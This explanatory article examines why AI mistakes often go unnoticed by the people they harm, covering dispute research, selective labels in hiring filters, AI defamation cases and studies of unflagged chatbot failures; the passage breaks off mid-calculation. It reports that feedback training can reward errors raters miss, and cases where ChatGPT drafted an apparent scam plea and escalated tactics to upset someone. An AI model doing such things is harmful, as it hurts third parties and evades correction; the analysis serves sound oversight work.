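# Whether AI mistakes are noticeable to the people they harm, and why that matters

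## What it means for an AI mistake to be noticed

An AI mistake is an output or action of an AI system that is wrong for its purpose, such as a false statement or a payment to the wrong account. Most ways of correcting these mistakes rely on a person noticing them. A user complains or a reviewer sends a draft back, and someone then fixes the case or the system behind it. But some mistakes are much harder to notice than others, and the people harmed by mistakes are often in a poor position to notice them.

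When a program crashes, its user knows at once that the software has failed. A wrong figure in a report is harder to notice. Suppose a clerk at a company that manages apartment buildings asks an AI system to draft a budget from a contractor's quotations. The quotations for a new roof add up to £140,000, but the draft says £40,000. That is a believable price for a roof, so the clerk's manager approves the budget and the company sets the owners' contributions to match. A year later the roofers send their bill, and a woman who has since bought one of the twenty flats has to pay another £5,000. She would have offered less for the flat if the budget had been right. She has never seen the budget and does not know that an AI system wrote it.

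The clerk in this story is the *user*, the person who gives the AI its task and receives its output. The manager is a *checker*, a person assigned to review or approve what the AI does. The flat's new owner is an *affected person*, anyone harmed by an AI mistake, whether or not they use the system. A user who loses work to a mistake is also an affected person. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separates the roles similarly. Its *Appendix A*, a catalogue of the people involved with AI systems, defines end users as those who use a system for specific purposes, and adds that affected individuals do not necessarily interact with it.

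The company might instead have used an *agent*, an AI system that uses tools to take actions such as editing files, sending messages or making payments. The wrong figure could then have gone straight into the owners' invoices, with no draft for the manager to read.

### Silent and visible failures

A mistake is a *silent failure* for a person who does not notice it when it happens, and a *visible failure* for a person who recognizes it as a mistake. The same mistake can be silent to one person and visible to another. The roof figure is silent to the clerk, the manager and the flat's owner. The contractor would spot it in seconds, since she remembers what she quoted, but nobody sends her the budget. Even a crash can be silent to some of the people it affects. If a payment program stops at two in the morning, the engineer on call notices, but the pensioner whose money will come three days late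 is asleep. Anyone who describes a system's errors as easy to spot should therefore say who would spot them.

People can also notice a harm without noticing the mistake that caused it. The flat's owner knows about the £5,000, but she assumes that is what living under an old roof costs.

An absence of complaints also doesn't prove that a failure was silent. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) classed 79% of the failures in a large sample of chatbot conversations as invisible, meaning that the user gave no overt sign of a problem. Some of those users accepted a wrong answer, but others probably saw the error and left. *Unflagged failure* is a safer name for these cases, because the user may have noticed the failure without showing it.

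### From harm to correction

An affected person's experience leads to a correction only if five things happen. The person must perceive the harm, see that it came from a mistake, trace the mistake to the AI and report it, and then someone with the power to act must do so. The flat's owner gets only as far as perceiving the harm.

Sociologists of law described a very similar sequence long before anyone applied it to AI. In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1981) argued that their field had concentrated on courts and so had missed most of what decides whether an injury is ever remedied. They divided the history of a dispute before it reaches court into three transformations. In *naming*, a person comes to see an experience as an injury. In *blaming*, the person holds somebody else at fault. In *claiming*, the person takes the grievance to whoever seems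 responsible and asks for a remedy.

An injury that has not yet been named is what they called an unperceived injurious experience. One of their examples is a population living downwind from a nuclear test site, where some people have cancer and do not know it. Another is shipyard workers who installed insulation. For years these workers took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after a decade in the job, and asbestosis became a basis for compensation only when they began to view their condition as a problem. They had the symptoms all along, much as the flat's owner has her bill.

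When an AI makes a mistake, it helps to distinguish blaming the institution from blaming the model. A customer may be sure that a bank has treated her wrongly but never learn that a model made the decision. Her complaint then goes to a branch employee, who may correct her account without changing the model.

Felstiner and colleagues also held that most injuries never become disputes, because people do not perceive them, do not blame anyone, or complain only to friends. People who blame themselves for an experience are less likely to see it as an injury, and less likely to voice a grievance if they do. This applies to a user who blames a bad answer on her own clumsy wording.

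People don't always go through these steps in order. *The dynamic and iterative pre-dispute phases*, a review of 572 articles that use or cite the naming, blaming and claiming framework, treats the original framework as too linear. Someone may complain on a suspicion and only learn what went wrong from the reply. The sequence is a simplification, but it is still useful for arithmetic.

### The arithmetic of the chain

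If each step depends on the one before, the chance that a mistake ends in a correction is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(corrected) = P(noticed) × P(traced to the AI, if noticed) × P(reported, if traced) × P(acted on, if reported)

The first factor is the affected person's *detection rate*, the share of actual errors that a given person or check catches. To catch an error, the affected person must both perceive the harm and recognise that a mistake caused it. The invented figures below follow 1,000 mistakes through two systems that differ only in how many of their mistakes people notice.

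| Step | Share that passes | Left if 50% notice | Left if 5% notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI makes a mistake | – | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The affected person notices it | 50% or 5% | 500 | 50 |
| The person traces it to the AI | 60% | 300 | 30 |
| The person reports it | 20% | 60 | 6 |
| Someone acts on the report | 50% | 30 | 3 |

Reports fall from 60 to 6, and corrections fall from 30 to 3. A company that judged its systems by complaints would rate the second one ten times as reliable, although both made 1,000 mistakes. Even if everyone who traced a mistake to the second system reported it, and the company acted on every report, there would be only 30 corrections, the same number as for the first system when four out of five people don't report the mistake.

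The calculation treats each mistake separately, which can make it too pessimistic. Suppose one fault harms 100 people in the same way, and a single successful report leads to a repair for all of them. If each person independently has a 3% chance of making a successful report, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. At 0.3% each, the rate in the table's last column, it is about 26%. Assuming independence is optimistic, though, because whatever hides a fault from one person often hides it from the others.

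Surveys of ordinary grievances provide real figures for the later steps. In 1975, Best and Andreasen interviewed 2,419 people in 34 American cities by telephone for *Consumer Response to Unsatisfactory Purchases*. Buyers complained about roughly a third of the problems they perceived, and somewhat over half of those complaints ended satisfactorily. Miller and Sarat (1981), in *Grievances, Claims, and Disputes*, studied more serious problems, mostly worth $1,000 or more. People pressed a claim in 71.8% of cases, but the figure for discrimination was only 29.4%. One possible explanation they considered was that people refused a job or a home need to find another more urgently than they need to contest the refusal.

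Neither survey measures the first factor. An interviewer cannot learn about an injury by asking someone who has not noticed it. Best and Andreasen explicitly excluded defects that buyers can hardly detect, such as harmful substances in food or unnecessary surgery, and Miller and Sarat began with grievances that people already recognised.

### What a person needs in order to notice

To notice a mistake, a person needs access to the output, a standard to compare it with, and an effect that appears soon enough to be connected with its cause. Research on how people catch their own errors suggests similar conditions. *Detection of Everyday Errors* (Sellen, 1994) analysed nearly 600 slips and mistakes from a diary study. People discovered them through the action itself, through its outcome, or because something in the surroundings stopped them from continuing. *Prospective issues for error detection*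 (Blavier, Rouy and colleagues, 2005) summarises what discovery through the outcome requires: the person must have expected something, be able to perceive the effects, be paying enough attention, and be able to link the surprise to the action.

People affected by an AI system's mistakes are in a worse position to notice them than those diarists. Someone who makes tea when she wanted coffee can compare the cup with her own intention, but a person uninvolved in the AI system's task has no such intention and must rely on the outcome, an obstruction, or word from somebody else. A crash is an obstruction, like a wrong key in a door. It stops work, so even an inattentive user with no particular expectations notices it.

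The flat's owner most clearly lacks access. Users can also lack it if an agent takes forty actions and sends them only a one-line confirmation.

A person with full access may still lack a standard to judge by. Someone who reads a contract in translation, without knowing the original language, can study every word and miss a reversed clause. The consumer survey offers some evidence of this. In 73% of cases where people mentioned breakage, they had already rated the purchase unsatisfactory. Faults of design, durability or ease of use, which take more judgement to identify, were more likely than breakage to come up only when the interviewer asked satisfied buyers how the purchase could have been better. Households of low socioeconomic status also perceived problems with 15.8% of their purchases, compared with 21.6% for households of high status. Best and Andreasen doubted that poorer households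 were buying better goods. They suggested that people who expect shoddy goods may not see the shoddiness as a defect. If so, a low standard can keep people from noticing errors, much as having no standard does.

Delay makes it harder for people to link an effect to its cause. In *Assessing Evidence for a Common Function of Delay in Causal Learning*, Greville and Buehner (2012) had 91 students press a button and judge how effectively it lit up a triangle. The triangle lit up immediately, after two seconds or after five, and sometimes at random. Their results agreed with earlier work in which causal ratings fell sharply once there was a delay. In the experiment they modelled theirs on, participants could not tell a delay of four seconds or more from no connection at all. We can infer little from delays of seconds in a laboratory about how many months are too many in a housing budget. Greville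 and Buehner also note that people cope better with a delay when they understand the mechanism or expect the wait. An owner who knew that last year's budget set this year's bill could connect the two.

Between 2013 and 2015, MiDAS, the automated system of Michigan's unemployment insurance agency, wrongly accused about 40,000 people of fraud, with an error rate that reached 93% (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). The system sent questionnaires to an online mailbox that people may have had no reason to check, according to Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*, and gave them ten days to answer. A letter charging them with fraud followed, and after a 30-day appeal period the state began to take money from their wages and tax refunds. Most cases had no human review at any stage, so no reviewer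 could notice the mistakes either.

One of the accused, Jason Doss, told Bridge Michigan that he learned of his penalty only when he found money missing from a paycheck in March 2015. The debt appeared to concern benefits he had already successfully defended before a judge. He could compare the debt with that ruling, so he concluded that there must be a mistake, but he still could not find out what he had supposedly done wrong. Even after claimants noticed the mistakes and sued in 2015, a court did not approve a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 of them until January 2024.

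### Where training on human feedback comes in

Besides repairing individual faults, developers can change a model's behaviour by *training on human feedback*, which means adjusting the model to produce more of what people rate or react to favourably. In a common version, people choose the better of two answers to the same request. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer, then adjusts the original model towards answers that the second one scores highly. Ratings from ordinary users, such as a thumbs up or down, can serve the same purpose. The ratings reflect what the raters saw. A rater who notices the £40,000 roof will mark the budget down, but one who misses it may prefer that budget for its clear layout. One argument that such training can favour hidden errors starts from this difference.

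If nobody notices a mistake, nobody complains about it, and developers may have no reason to look for the fault and fix it. The mistake also does not lower the ratings people give, so training on those ratings does not make the model less likely to repeat it.

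## List who can be harmed and what each of them can see

Anyone who designs or reviews the oversight of an AI system can start by listing, for each use, the people a mistake could harm. They can then check whether each person meets the three conditions for noticing a mistake: access to the output, a standard to judge it by, and an effect that appears soon. Oversight should not rely on anyone who fails to meet all three to report mistakes.

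A company needs a separate list for each use of a model, even if the same model writes its advertisements and sorts its job applications. The marketing staff read an advertisement before it appears and know what the product costs, so they can notice a wrong price, but a job applicant never sees the score that ruled her out.

### A worked case: a hiring filter

Suppose a delivery company is so short of drivers that it will hire everyone suitable. An AI filter scores 1,000 applications and passes the top 200 to a recruiter, who checks their papers and hires them all. The other 800 people get an automatic email. Nobody at the company knows that the filter treats driving licences from abroad as missing.

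| Person | Access to the output | Standard to compare it with | Timing of the effect | Errors the person can notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter (the user) | Sees the 200 applications that pass, and could open the other 800 | Knows what the job requires | Hears about bad drivers after some weeks, and nothing about rejected ones | Some wrong acceptances; wrong rejections only if she opens the rejected files |
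| Rejected applicant | Sees a standard email with no score or reason | Knows her own record, but not the cut-off or the other applicants | Immediate, but a correct rejection looks the same | Almost none |
| Hired applicant | Sees the job offer, but not the score | Learns on the road whether she can do the job | Days or weeks | Her own wrong acceptance, though she may blame herself |
| Employer | Sees accident and delivery figures for the people it hired | Compares them with its targets | Months | Wrong acceptances, mostly as a poor average |

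Nobody in the table will notice a wrong rejection during normal work. The recruiter comes closest, because she has the files and would recognise a valid foreign licence, but she has no reason to open the 800. Asking her to read a few dozen each month would give her a reason to.

The fault also harms the company, which keeps advertising for drivers after turning good ones away. Its managers can see that they are short of drivers, but they will probably blame the labour market.

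### What users can judge, and when

The second condition, a standard to compare with, is the hardest to assess through desk research, but a classification from economics helps. *Information and Consumer Behavior* (Nelson, 1970) separates the qualities a buyer can inspect before paying from those she learns about only through use. A shopper can see whether a coat fits, but she has to buy a can of tuna to find out how it tastes. Economists call the coat a *search good* and the tuna an *experience good*.

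*Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added *credence* qualities, which a buyer cannot easily judge even after use. One of its examples is appendix removal, where the patient feels the same afterwards whether or not the appendix was diseased. This limits what a seller can learn from repeat custom. A buyer who dislikes one brand of tuna can switch to another, but a patient who has lost a healthy appendix may recommend the surgeon.

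Most AI outputs have qualities of all three kinds. A programmer can find a syntax error in AI-written code by running it before she accepts it. She may learn that the code is slow only after a month of heavy use. She may never discover a security hole, even after an intruder has used it to copy the customer database. Programmers have an advantage over most users because they can write tests that expose some hidden faults before release.

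A bilingual reader can inspect a translation in the same way. For someone who reads only one of the languages, its accuracy is mostly a credence quality, although a puzzled reply sometimes reveals an error.

Mistakes in legal advice are even harder to notice. A client can check whether a case cited by a chatbot exists, but she learns whether a contract clause protects her only if a dispute arises, perhaps ten years later, and most contracts never lead to one. Even in court, winning or losing doesn't prove whether the advice was good. Natural recovery can also hide mistakes in medical advice. Most sore throats get better within a week or so whatever the patient takes, so someone who follows useless advice will often conclude that it worked.

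Darby and Karni acknowledged that the distinction between experience and credence qualities is less clear when a quality takes a long time to show. For oversight, an error that shows up after ten years is little better than one that never does, because by then the model will have given the same advice to many other people. The classification also takes the buyer's point of view, so if a landlord uses AI to translate a lease, the designer has to ask separately what the tenant can judge.

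### Wrong rejections leave no record

The hiring filter can fail by accepting an unqualified person or by turning away a qualified one. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) counts both as failures, and counts hiring a qualified person or turning away an unqualified one as successes. The employer sees how people perform only if it hires them.

Suppose that a year later 160 of the 200 new drivers are doing well and 40 are not. Suppose also that 240 of the people the filter rejected would have done well.

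| | Does or would do the job well | Does not or would not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Rejected | 240 (unobserved) | 560 (unobserved) | 800 |

The filter has made 280 mistakes. The company can see 40 of them, the hires who failed, and it reports that 80% of its hires succeed. The other 240 are rejected applicants who would have done well, and the company's records would be the same if there had been only ten of them.

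Computer scientists call this the *selective labels problem*, where a label is the known outcome they use to train or test a model. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues set it out formally in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) summarises their result as showing that the outcomes of existing human decisions can severely limit what anyone learns about alternative decisions. D'Amour (2025) similarly writes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the evaluation data come from the same decision system that people want to improve.

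Suppose a vendor offers the company a new filter and runs it on the same 1,000 applications. It also picks 200 people. The company hired 120 of them, and 105 did well. The old filter rejected the other 80, so nobody knows how they would have done. If all 80 would have failed, the new filter's success rate is 105 out of 200, or 52.5%. If all 80 would have succeeded, it is 185 out of 200, or 92.5%. The old filter's 80% lies between the two, so the company can't tell from its records which filter is better. A vendor who counted only the 120 known cases would advertise a rate of 87.5%.

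*Hiring as Exploration* (2024), a study of résumé screening, had this gap in its archival data. The records included demographics for every applicant, but hiring and offer outcomes only for those who were interviewed. When an algorithm chose an applicant who hadn't been interviewed, there was no outcome to check that choice against.

When a human made the original hiring decisions, it can be wrong to assume that rejected applicants would have performed like hired people who resemble them on paper. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that a decision maker such as a judge may observe things that the recorded data leave out. For example, a recruiter might have turned someone down after an abusive phone call that she never wrote up. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring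 such hidden reasons leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations.

Everything an automatic filter used is on file, so hidden phone calls are not a problem, but there is a different obstacle. Common corrections assume that every person had at least some chance of entering the data. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this is rarely reasonable, because people who look like easy rejections never appear among the known outcomes. The delivery company, for example, has hired nobody with a foreign licence through the filter, so its results include no successful driver who would contradict the filter's rule. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an extreme toy example in which everyone the model accepts turns out well, so the records contain only successes, regardless of what would have happened to everyone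 else.

The company also can't assume it knows which way the missing records skew its data. *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) considers a hiring manager who demands higher predicted productivity from African American applicants than from white ones. She hires fewer African Americans, but those she does hire have met a higher standard. An algorithm trained on her hires therefore predicts higher productivity for African Americans, and the more biased she was, the more of them it would hire. This reversal depends on the manager having discriminated in this particular way.

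Managers hear complaints about bad drivers but none about the good drivers they turned away, so they have a reason to raise the filter's cut-off. Suppose they raise it until only 100 people pass, of whom 90 do well. The recorded success rate rises from 80% to 90%, but the filter now rejects 310 suitable people, and its total mistakes rise from 280 to 320.

The same pattern occurs wherever a decision prevents an outcome or stops anyone from checking it. A court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if a judge releases the defendant before trial. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* explains that medical researchers have long studied a closely related problem called *verification bias*. Estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong when only some patients get the definitive test afterward. If doctors send mainly patients who test positive at first, they will find many of the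 false alarms but few of the missed cases.

A wrong decision against someone is sometimes easier to notice than a wrong decision in their favor. When Michigan's MiDAS system wrongly accused people of fraud, they eventually noticed money missing from their wages, but any fraud it missed would have produced no letter or deduction. For each decision on the list, a designer should ask which of the two errors would leave someone with evidence.

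### False statements about people who never see them

When a chatbot tells a user something false about another person, the user usually has no way to judge whether it is true. The person described would know at once that it was false, but doesn't see the statement.

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, discovered a false statement about himself by asking ChatGPT who he was. The answer correctly gave his home town and the number of his sons, but falsely said he had murdered two of them and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. The digital rights organisation noyb's *Complaint* (2025) asks Norway's data protection authority to order OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to delete the output and correct the model, and suggests a fine. OpenAI said the case concerned an earlier version of ChatGPT, according to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*.

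Holmen was deeply troubled by what he read, but noyb names no other reader, so the complaint does not establish that the story damaged his reputation. ChatGPT had stopped giving the story by the time heise online published *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, which reports noyb's view that the change came from the chatbot's new access to the internet. If Holmen had first asked then, he would not have seen the story, even if neighbours had read it earlier.

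Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, learned of a false statement about itself from customers who believed it. According to Deccan Herald's *Who pays when AI is wrong*, its sales staff noticed an unusual number of cancelled contracts late in 2024 and asked the former customers why. The customers had concluded from Google searches that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No such lawsuit had ever existed. The company's complaint, *LTL LED, LLC v. Google LLC* (2025), dates the discovery somewhat earlier, to about 2 September 2024.

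Wolf River alleges that the AI summary at the top of Google's results cited four sources, none of which supported the claim. One was a publication by the attorney general that named ten other parties. A customer who opened it could have checked the summary against it, but the links may have made the summary look already checked. The company also could not find every version with a single search. One search wording brought up a summary mentioning a lawsuit from 2022, and another brought up one mentioning a lawsuit from March 2024. Some answers included advice to complain to the attorney general, and Wolf River alleges that several customers did, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*.

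The company cited $388,000 in terminated contracts in its complaint, but told Google that it had lost nearly $25 million in sales in 2024. Customers who cancel can tell the company why, but it can only estimate the sales it lost from people who read the summary and never called. No court has yet tested either figure. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota state court because Google had missed the deadline for moving it to federal court (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business*, 2026). The decision did not address whether Google was liable.

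A mistake can continue even after the person it harms notices it. Google said it had acted quickly to fix the Wolf River problem, but a search in November 2025 still produced the false claim. *Google found responsible for AI generated search results* reports that an AI summary linked two German publishers to dubious business practices because it had confused them with other companies. They sent Google a formal legal warning, but a later search returned much the same answer, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*. On 28 May 2026 a Munich court held Google directly liable, and Google said it planned to appeal, according to TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims*. In the United States, James Keene, an author and television producer, alleges that Google's summaries kept making false claims about him until at least late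 September 2026, long after he had told the company. A judge has let part of his case proceed, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026).

An earlier American case shows why it is difficult to rely on the courts to expose such mistakes. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court dismissed the case in May 2025, partly because the journalist had not believed the answer and had quickly checked it. Under that reasoning, a false statement is defamatory only if its reader takes it as fact, and such a reader has little reason to ask the target about it. Wolf River found its witnesses only because they were already customers and its staff asked them.

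### Discrimination that looks like an ordinary refusal

A person can know her own qualifications, read a decision about herself and still not see that it discriminates against her, because she would need to know how the system treated other people. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, argue that this makes automated discrimination harder to detect than human discrimination. A prejudiced manager may give himself away with a remark or a hostile manner, but an algorithm gives no equivalent signal. European non-discrimination law has relied heavily on people's intuition that they have been treated unfairly, so victims who never suspect it are unlikely to bring a claim.

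A rejected applicant can learn little about bias from her own rejection. Suppose a hiring filter passes 20% of men and only 10% of equally qualified women. Out of 1,000 women, it rejects 900, whereas a filter that passed women at the men's rate would reject 800. The bias denies 100 women an interview, but none of the 900 can tell whether she is one of those 100. If a woman initially thinks this filter is equally likely to be fair or biased in this way, a rejection should raise her probability of bias from 50% to only about 53%, which is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8). An explanation of her own score might not help much, because it would leave out everyone else's.

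The employer could see the pattern by comparing the pass rates for men and women, if it records applicants' sex. People who are never shown an opportunity are even less able to notice the harm than the rejected women. If a system shows a job advertisement mostly to men, a woman who would have applied doesn't receive a rejection that could make her suspect a problem.

### What the list cannot catch

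A list includes only the harms its writers thought of. The hiring table has no row for the cyclist an unsuitable driver knocks down, or for the colleagues who take over that driver's route. For Google's summaries, a team might have listed searchers and the websites in the results, but could easily have left out the companies that people search for, such as Wolf River. Asking outsiders to read the list will add some rows, especially if they have done the work the AI is taking over, but it will not reveal a harm that none of them has encountered or imagined.

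Small harms to many people are easy to underrate, even when they are on the list. If an AI pricing system overcharges two million shoppers by 30 pence each, they lose £600,000 in total, but hardly anyone will check a receipt for an error that small. A designer who considers one shopper at a time will see a trivial loss. Writing the number of people affected beside each row lets the designer work out the total, though somebody must first suspect that the prices are wrong.

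## Estimate how many failures go unreported

A company that has listed everyone its AI system could harm still does not know how many mistakes go unreported. The buttons for rating a chatbot's answers are little help, because users rarely press them. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of messages from 372 Google developers to an AI coding assistant. The developers sent about 36,000 messages and rated about 200 of the replies, or 0.6%.

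The replies people do rate are not a fair sample either. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which uses ratings of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, warns that people may be more likely to rate a conversation that went notably well or badly. A subtly wrong answer seems ordinary to its user, so it may be less likely to get a rating.

Researchers can instead look for failures in the conversations themselves, whether or not the user complained.

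### A count of failures in 100,000 conversations

Potts and Sudhof got their 79% figure from a count of this kind, using 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection that began in April 2023. People got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their conversations without their names.

AI annotators labelled the conversations in two stages. Three models separately tagged each conversation with signals, such as a factual error by the AI or a correction by the user. One model then used the tags to decide whether there had been a failure and whether the user reacted to it. It found failures in 62,557 conversations. In 79% of these, the user showed no overt reaction, and in 12% the user visibly reacted. The other 9% were mixed. For example, a user might correct a wrong date but not mention a requirement the AI had dropped.

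Potts and Sudhof sorted the unflagged failures into eight types, and one conversation can belong to several.

| Type | What happens |
|---|---|
| Confidence trap | The AI states something false with certainty, and the user accepts it |
| Silent mismatch | The AI answers a different question, plausibly enough that nobody remarks on it |
| Drift | The conversation loses its connection to what the user wanted |
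| Death spiral | The AI repeats much the same answer despite the user's corrections |
| Contradiction unravel | The AI contradicts its earlier statement without admitting the change |
| Walkaway | The user leaves with the problem unsolved and does not say so |
| Partial recovery | The AI or the user repairs part of the failure, but the user's goal is not fully met |
| Mystery failure | The user's goal is not met, and no other type explains why |

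In an earlier version of the study, drift and the confidence trap were the two most common types of failure, and each outnumbered all visible failures combined. Software development had an unusually high rate of visible failures. Potts and Sudhof suggest this is because code is easy to check and many of the people asking for it are experts.

### How many of those failures were silent?

Users may have noticed some of the unflagged failures, especially the walkaways. The annotators' instructions allowed for this by defining an invisible failure as one where the user "did not catch it or react to it".

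Separating noticed failures from silent ones requires asking users. In *MonitrLLM*, Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues (2026) collected 194 ChatGPT conversations from 25 college students, along with the students' notes on how each had gone. The students reported failures in 45 of them. One student sent 16 follow-up messages and rated the conversation 4 out of 5, but wrote in the notes that about 10% of the answers had been inaccurate. Nothing in the transcript suggested a failure. An annotator with only the transcript could have classed the conversation as a success or, after spotting the errors, as an invisible failure, even though the student had noticed them. The sample is small, and the students chose which conversations to submit, so the data can't be used to estimate what share of unflagged failures users notice.

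The length of the conversations matters even more. In about 63% of the WildChat conversations, the user sent one message, got one answer and left, so the transcript could not contain a reaction to a failure. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at longer conversations, the share of failures that were invisible fell from 79% to 50%.

Single-turn conversations could explain that whole difference. If every single-turn failure counts as invisible, along with half of the failures in longer conversations, then 58% of all failures would have to come from single-turn conversations to reach 79% overall (0.58 × 100% + 0.42 × 50% = 79%). Single-turn conversations make up close to that share of the sample.

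The 50% figure is also an imperfect estimate of silent failures. People often keep writing because something has gone wrong. In the student study, 30% of conversations with follow-up messages failed, compared with 12% of those without. Longer conversations therefore include many users who noticed a problem and leave out those who accepted a wrong first answer and stopped there.

### How reliable are the AI annotators?

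The number of failures depends heavily on what the annotators count. The earlier version of the study counted only failures to meet the user's goal, and found them in 18% of conversations instead of 63%. The share of failures that were invisible was almost the same, at 78%. That share is therefore more dependable than the failure rate, and 63% is not a reliable estimate of how often ChatGPT fails.

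The annotators also agreed less often on whether a failure was invisible when they worked only from the transcript (75% of cases) than when they worked only from the tags (91%). For the walkaway, agreement from the transcript alone was 49%. The high agreement when working from the tags shows that the second stage is consistent, but if the tags are wrong, the annotators may agree on a wrong answer.

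AI annotators can also overlook problems that users see. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, took real conversations in which a user had pointed out a problem and had a model revise the faulty answer twice, once with the user's comment and once without it. An AI judge then compared the two revisions in cases where only the one made with the comment fixed the problem. The judge chose the fixed one in only 34% of cases when a large model had made the revisions, and in 54% when a small one had. These figures are rough because another AI decided which revisions had fixed the problem, and human reviewers often disagreed with it. In a cleaner test with planted errors, the judge chose correctly in 55% and 81% of cases.

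If annotators miss the same subtle errors as users, those errors are missing from the 62,557, and the true invisible share is higher than 79%. Users who noticed a failure but kept quiet reduce the share of silent failures. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

### Do newer models fail less?

ChatGPT has improved a great deal since these conversations, so Potts and Sudhof ran a test with models from 2026. The failure rate dropped from 41.7% to under 10%, but most of the remaining failures were still unflagged.

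The drop was larger than an earlier forecast implied. For the first version of the study, Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed about 1,000 of the failures and judged that 94% would probably persist with a more capable model. In the rerun, more than three quarters of the failures disappeared.

However, the rerun simulated only single-turn conversations, so users had no chance to object to the model's answer. This is why a large share of the remaining failures went unflagged, and the share is not evidence of what people notice. The rerun also could not produce death spirals or gradual drift, which take several turns, so the failure rate in long conversations may have fallen by less than the rerun shows.

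The annotators may also have had a harder job. Potts and Sudhof acknowledged that their original labels may have been good partly because the annotator was much more capable than the model it judged. An annotator judging a model as capable as itself lacks that advantage and may miss more failures.

### Skilled users object more often

*A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) examines whether a user's skill with AI affects which failures become visible. Potts and Sudhof labelled about 27,000 WildChat conversations from May 2023 to July 2025 and sorted the users into four skill levels. They left two unusual groups of conversations out of the main analysis, one of which seemed to come from somebody running a chatbot for players of an online game.

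The least skilled users had failures in 24% of their conversations, and 85.6% of those failures were invisible. The most skilled users had failures in 64%, but 22.1% of those were invisible. The most skilled users also set harder tasks, with an average complexity of 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.5 for the least skilled. The table shows these rates as numbers per 1,000 conversations.

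| Per 1,000 conversations | Least skilled users | Most skilled users |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 240 | 640 |
| Failures with no reaction | 205 | 141 |
| Failures with some reaction | 35 | 499 |

A company that counted reactions would conclude that its system fails experts 14 times as often as beginners, when the real ratio is less than three. It might then spend its whole repair budget on the experts' problems, even though beginners have more unflagged failures on easier tasks.

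Skilled users also have longer conversations, which give them more chances to react to a failure. Potts and Sudhof fitted a statistical model to account for conversation length and task complexity. With both held constant, each step up the skill scale roughly doubled the odds that a failure was visible. Among users of the same skill, each extra point of complexity cut those odds by about 37%.

This result is partly circular. An AI annotator judged each user's skill from the same conversation in which it looked for failures, and it counted passive acceptance of answers as a sign of low skill. A user could therefore get a low skill rating for not objecting to a wrong answer. An independent measure of skill, such as a test taken beforehand, would show how much of the difference is real.

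### Searching for users whose mood worsens

A company can look for signs of trouble other than complaints. The Google study searched developers' messages for positive or negative feeling and found it in about 8% of them, more than 13 times the share with a rating. Nam and colleagues point out that these messages show what a user thinks of an answer, and that a user may be happy with an answer that is subtly wrong.

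OpenAI uses a similar signal to look for unknown faults in ChatGPT. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how AI judges search past conversations for users whose mood gets worse. For each conversation, a judge checks whether ChatGPT did anything that might have caused the change and quotes the evidence. The judges then group similar cases to find patterns. Conversations with a worsening mood were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave.

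This makes the search a good way to choose conversations for review, but it could still miss most violations. Suppose mood worsens in 10,000 out of 100,000 conversations. If 2% of those contain a violation, and 1% of the other 90,000 do, the search covers 200 violations and misses 900.

Some faults become known only because the user returns to report them. In one of Sheahan's examples, a user made an ambiguous request for a macro, a small program inside a spreadsheet, to delete certain data. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows. The user ran it, lost all the data and came back annoyed. Sheahan notes that the fault would have been difficult to detect without that message. If the user had given up instead, the conversation would have ended with the macro and no sign of trouble.

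The method is weakest when the harm falls on somebody outside the conversation. One user asked ChatGPT to polish messages begging another person for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. ChatGPT had earlier cautioned against asking for money, but it wrote the message. The search picked up the conversation because the pleas described the sender's distress, which the judge read as the user's. Sheahan calls this "a fortunate catch". The search would probably have missed a scammer who asked for a cheerful message about a birthday present, because that conversation would have shown no distress.

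In another example, a user wanted to make a girl cry, and ChatGPT suggested increasingly aggressive tactics. The judge found the conversation because the user grew anxious while waiting for her to reply. If she had replied quickly, the user might have stayed happy and the judge might have missed the conversation, because the data didn't include her distress.

### Plant known errors

A company can't tell from these figures how many of its own system's errors go unnoticed. It can estimate the number by planting some errors and counting how many of them people catch. Software engineers did this in the 1970s, adding known bugs to a program to see how many its testers would find.

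Suppose the company that manages apartment buildings wants to know how many wrong figures get past its managers. It plants 50 errors in the draft budgets they review, and they catch 20. Their detection rate for planted errors is 40%. Over the same period they catch 80 real errors. If they catch real errors at the same rate, the total is:

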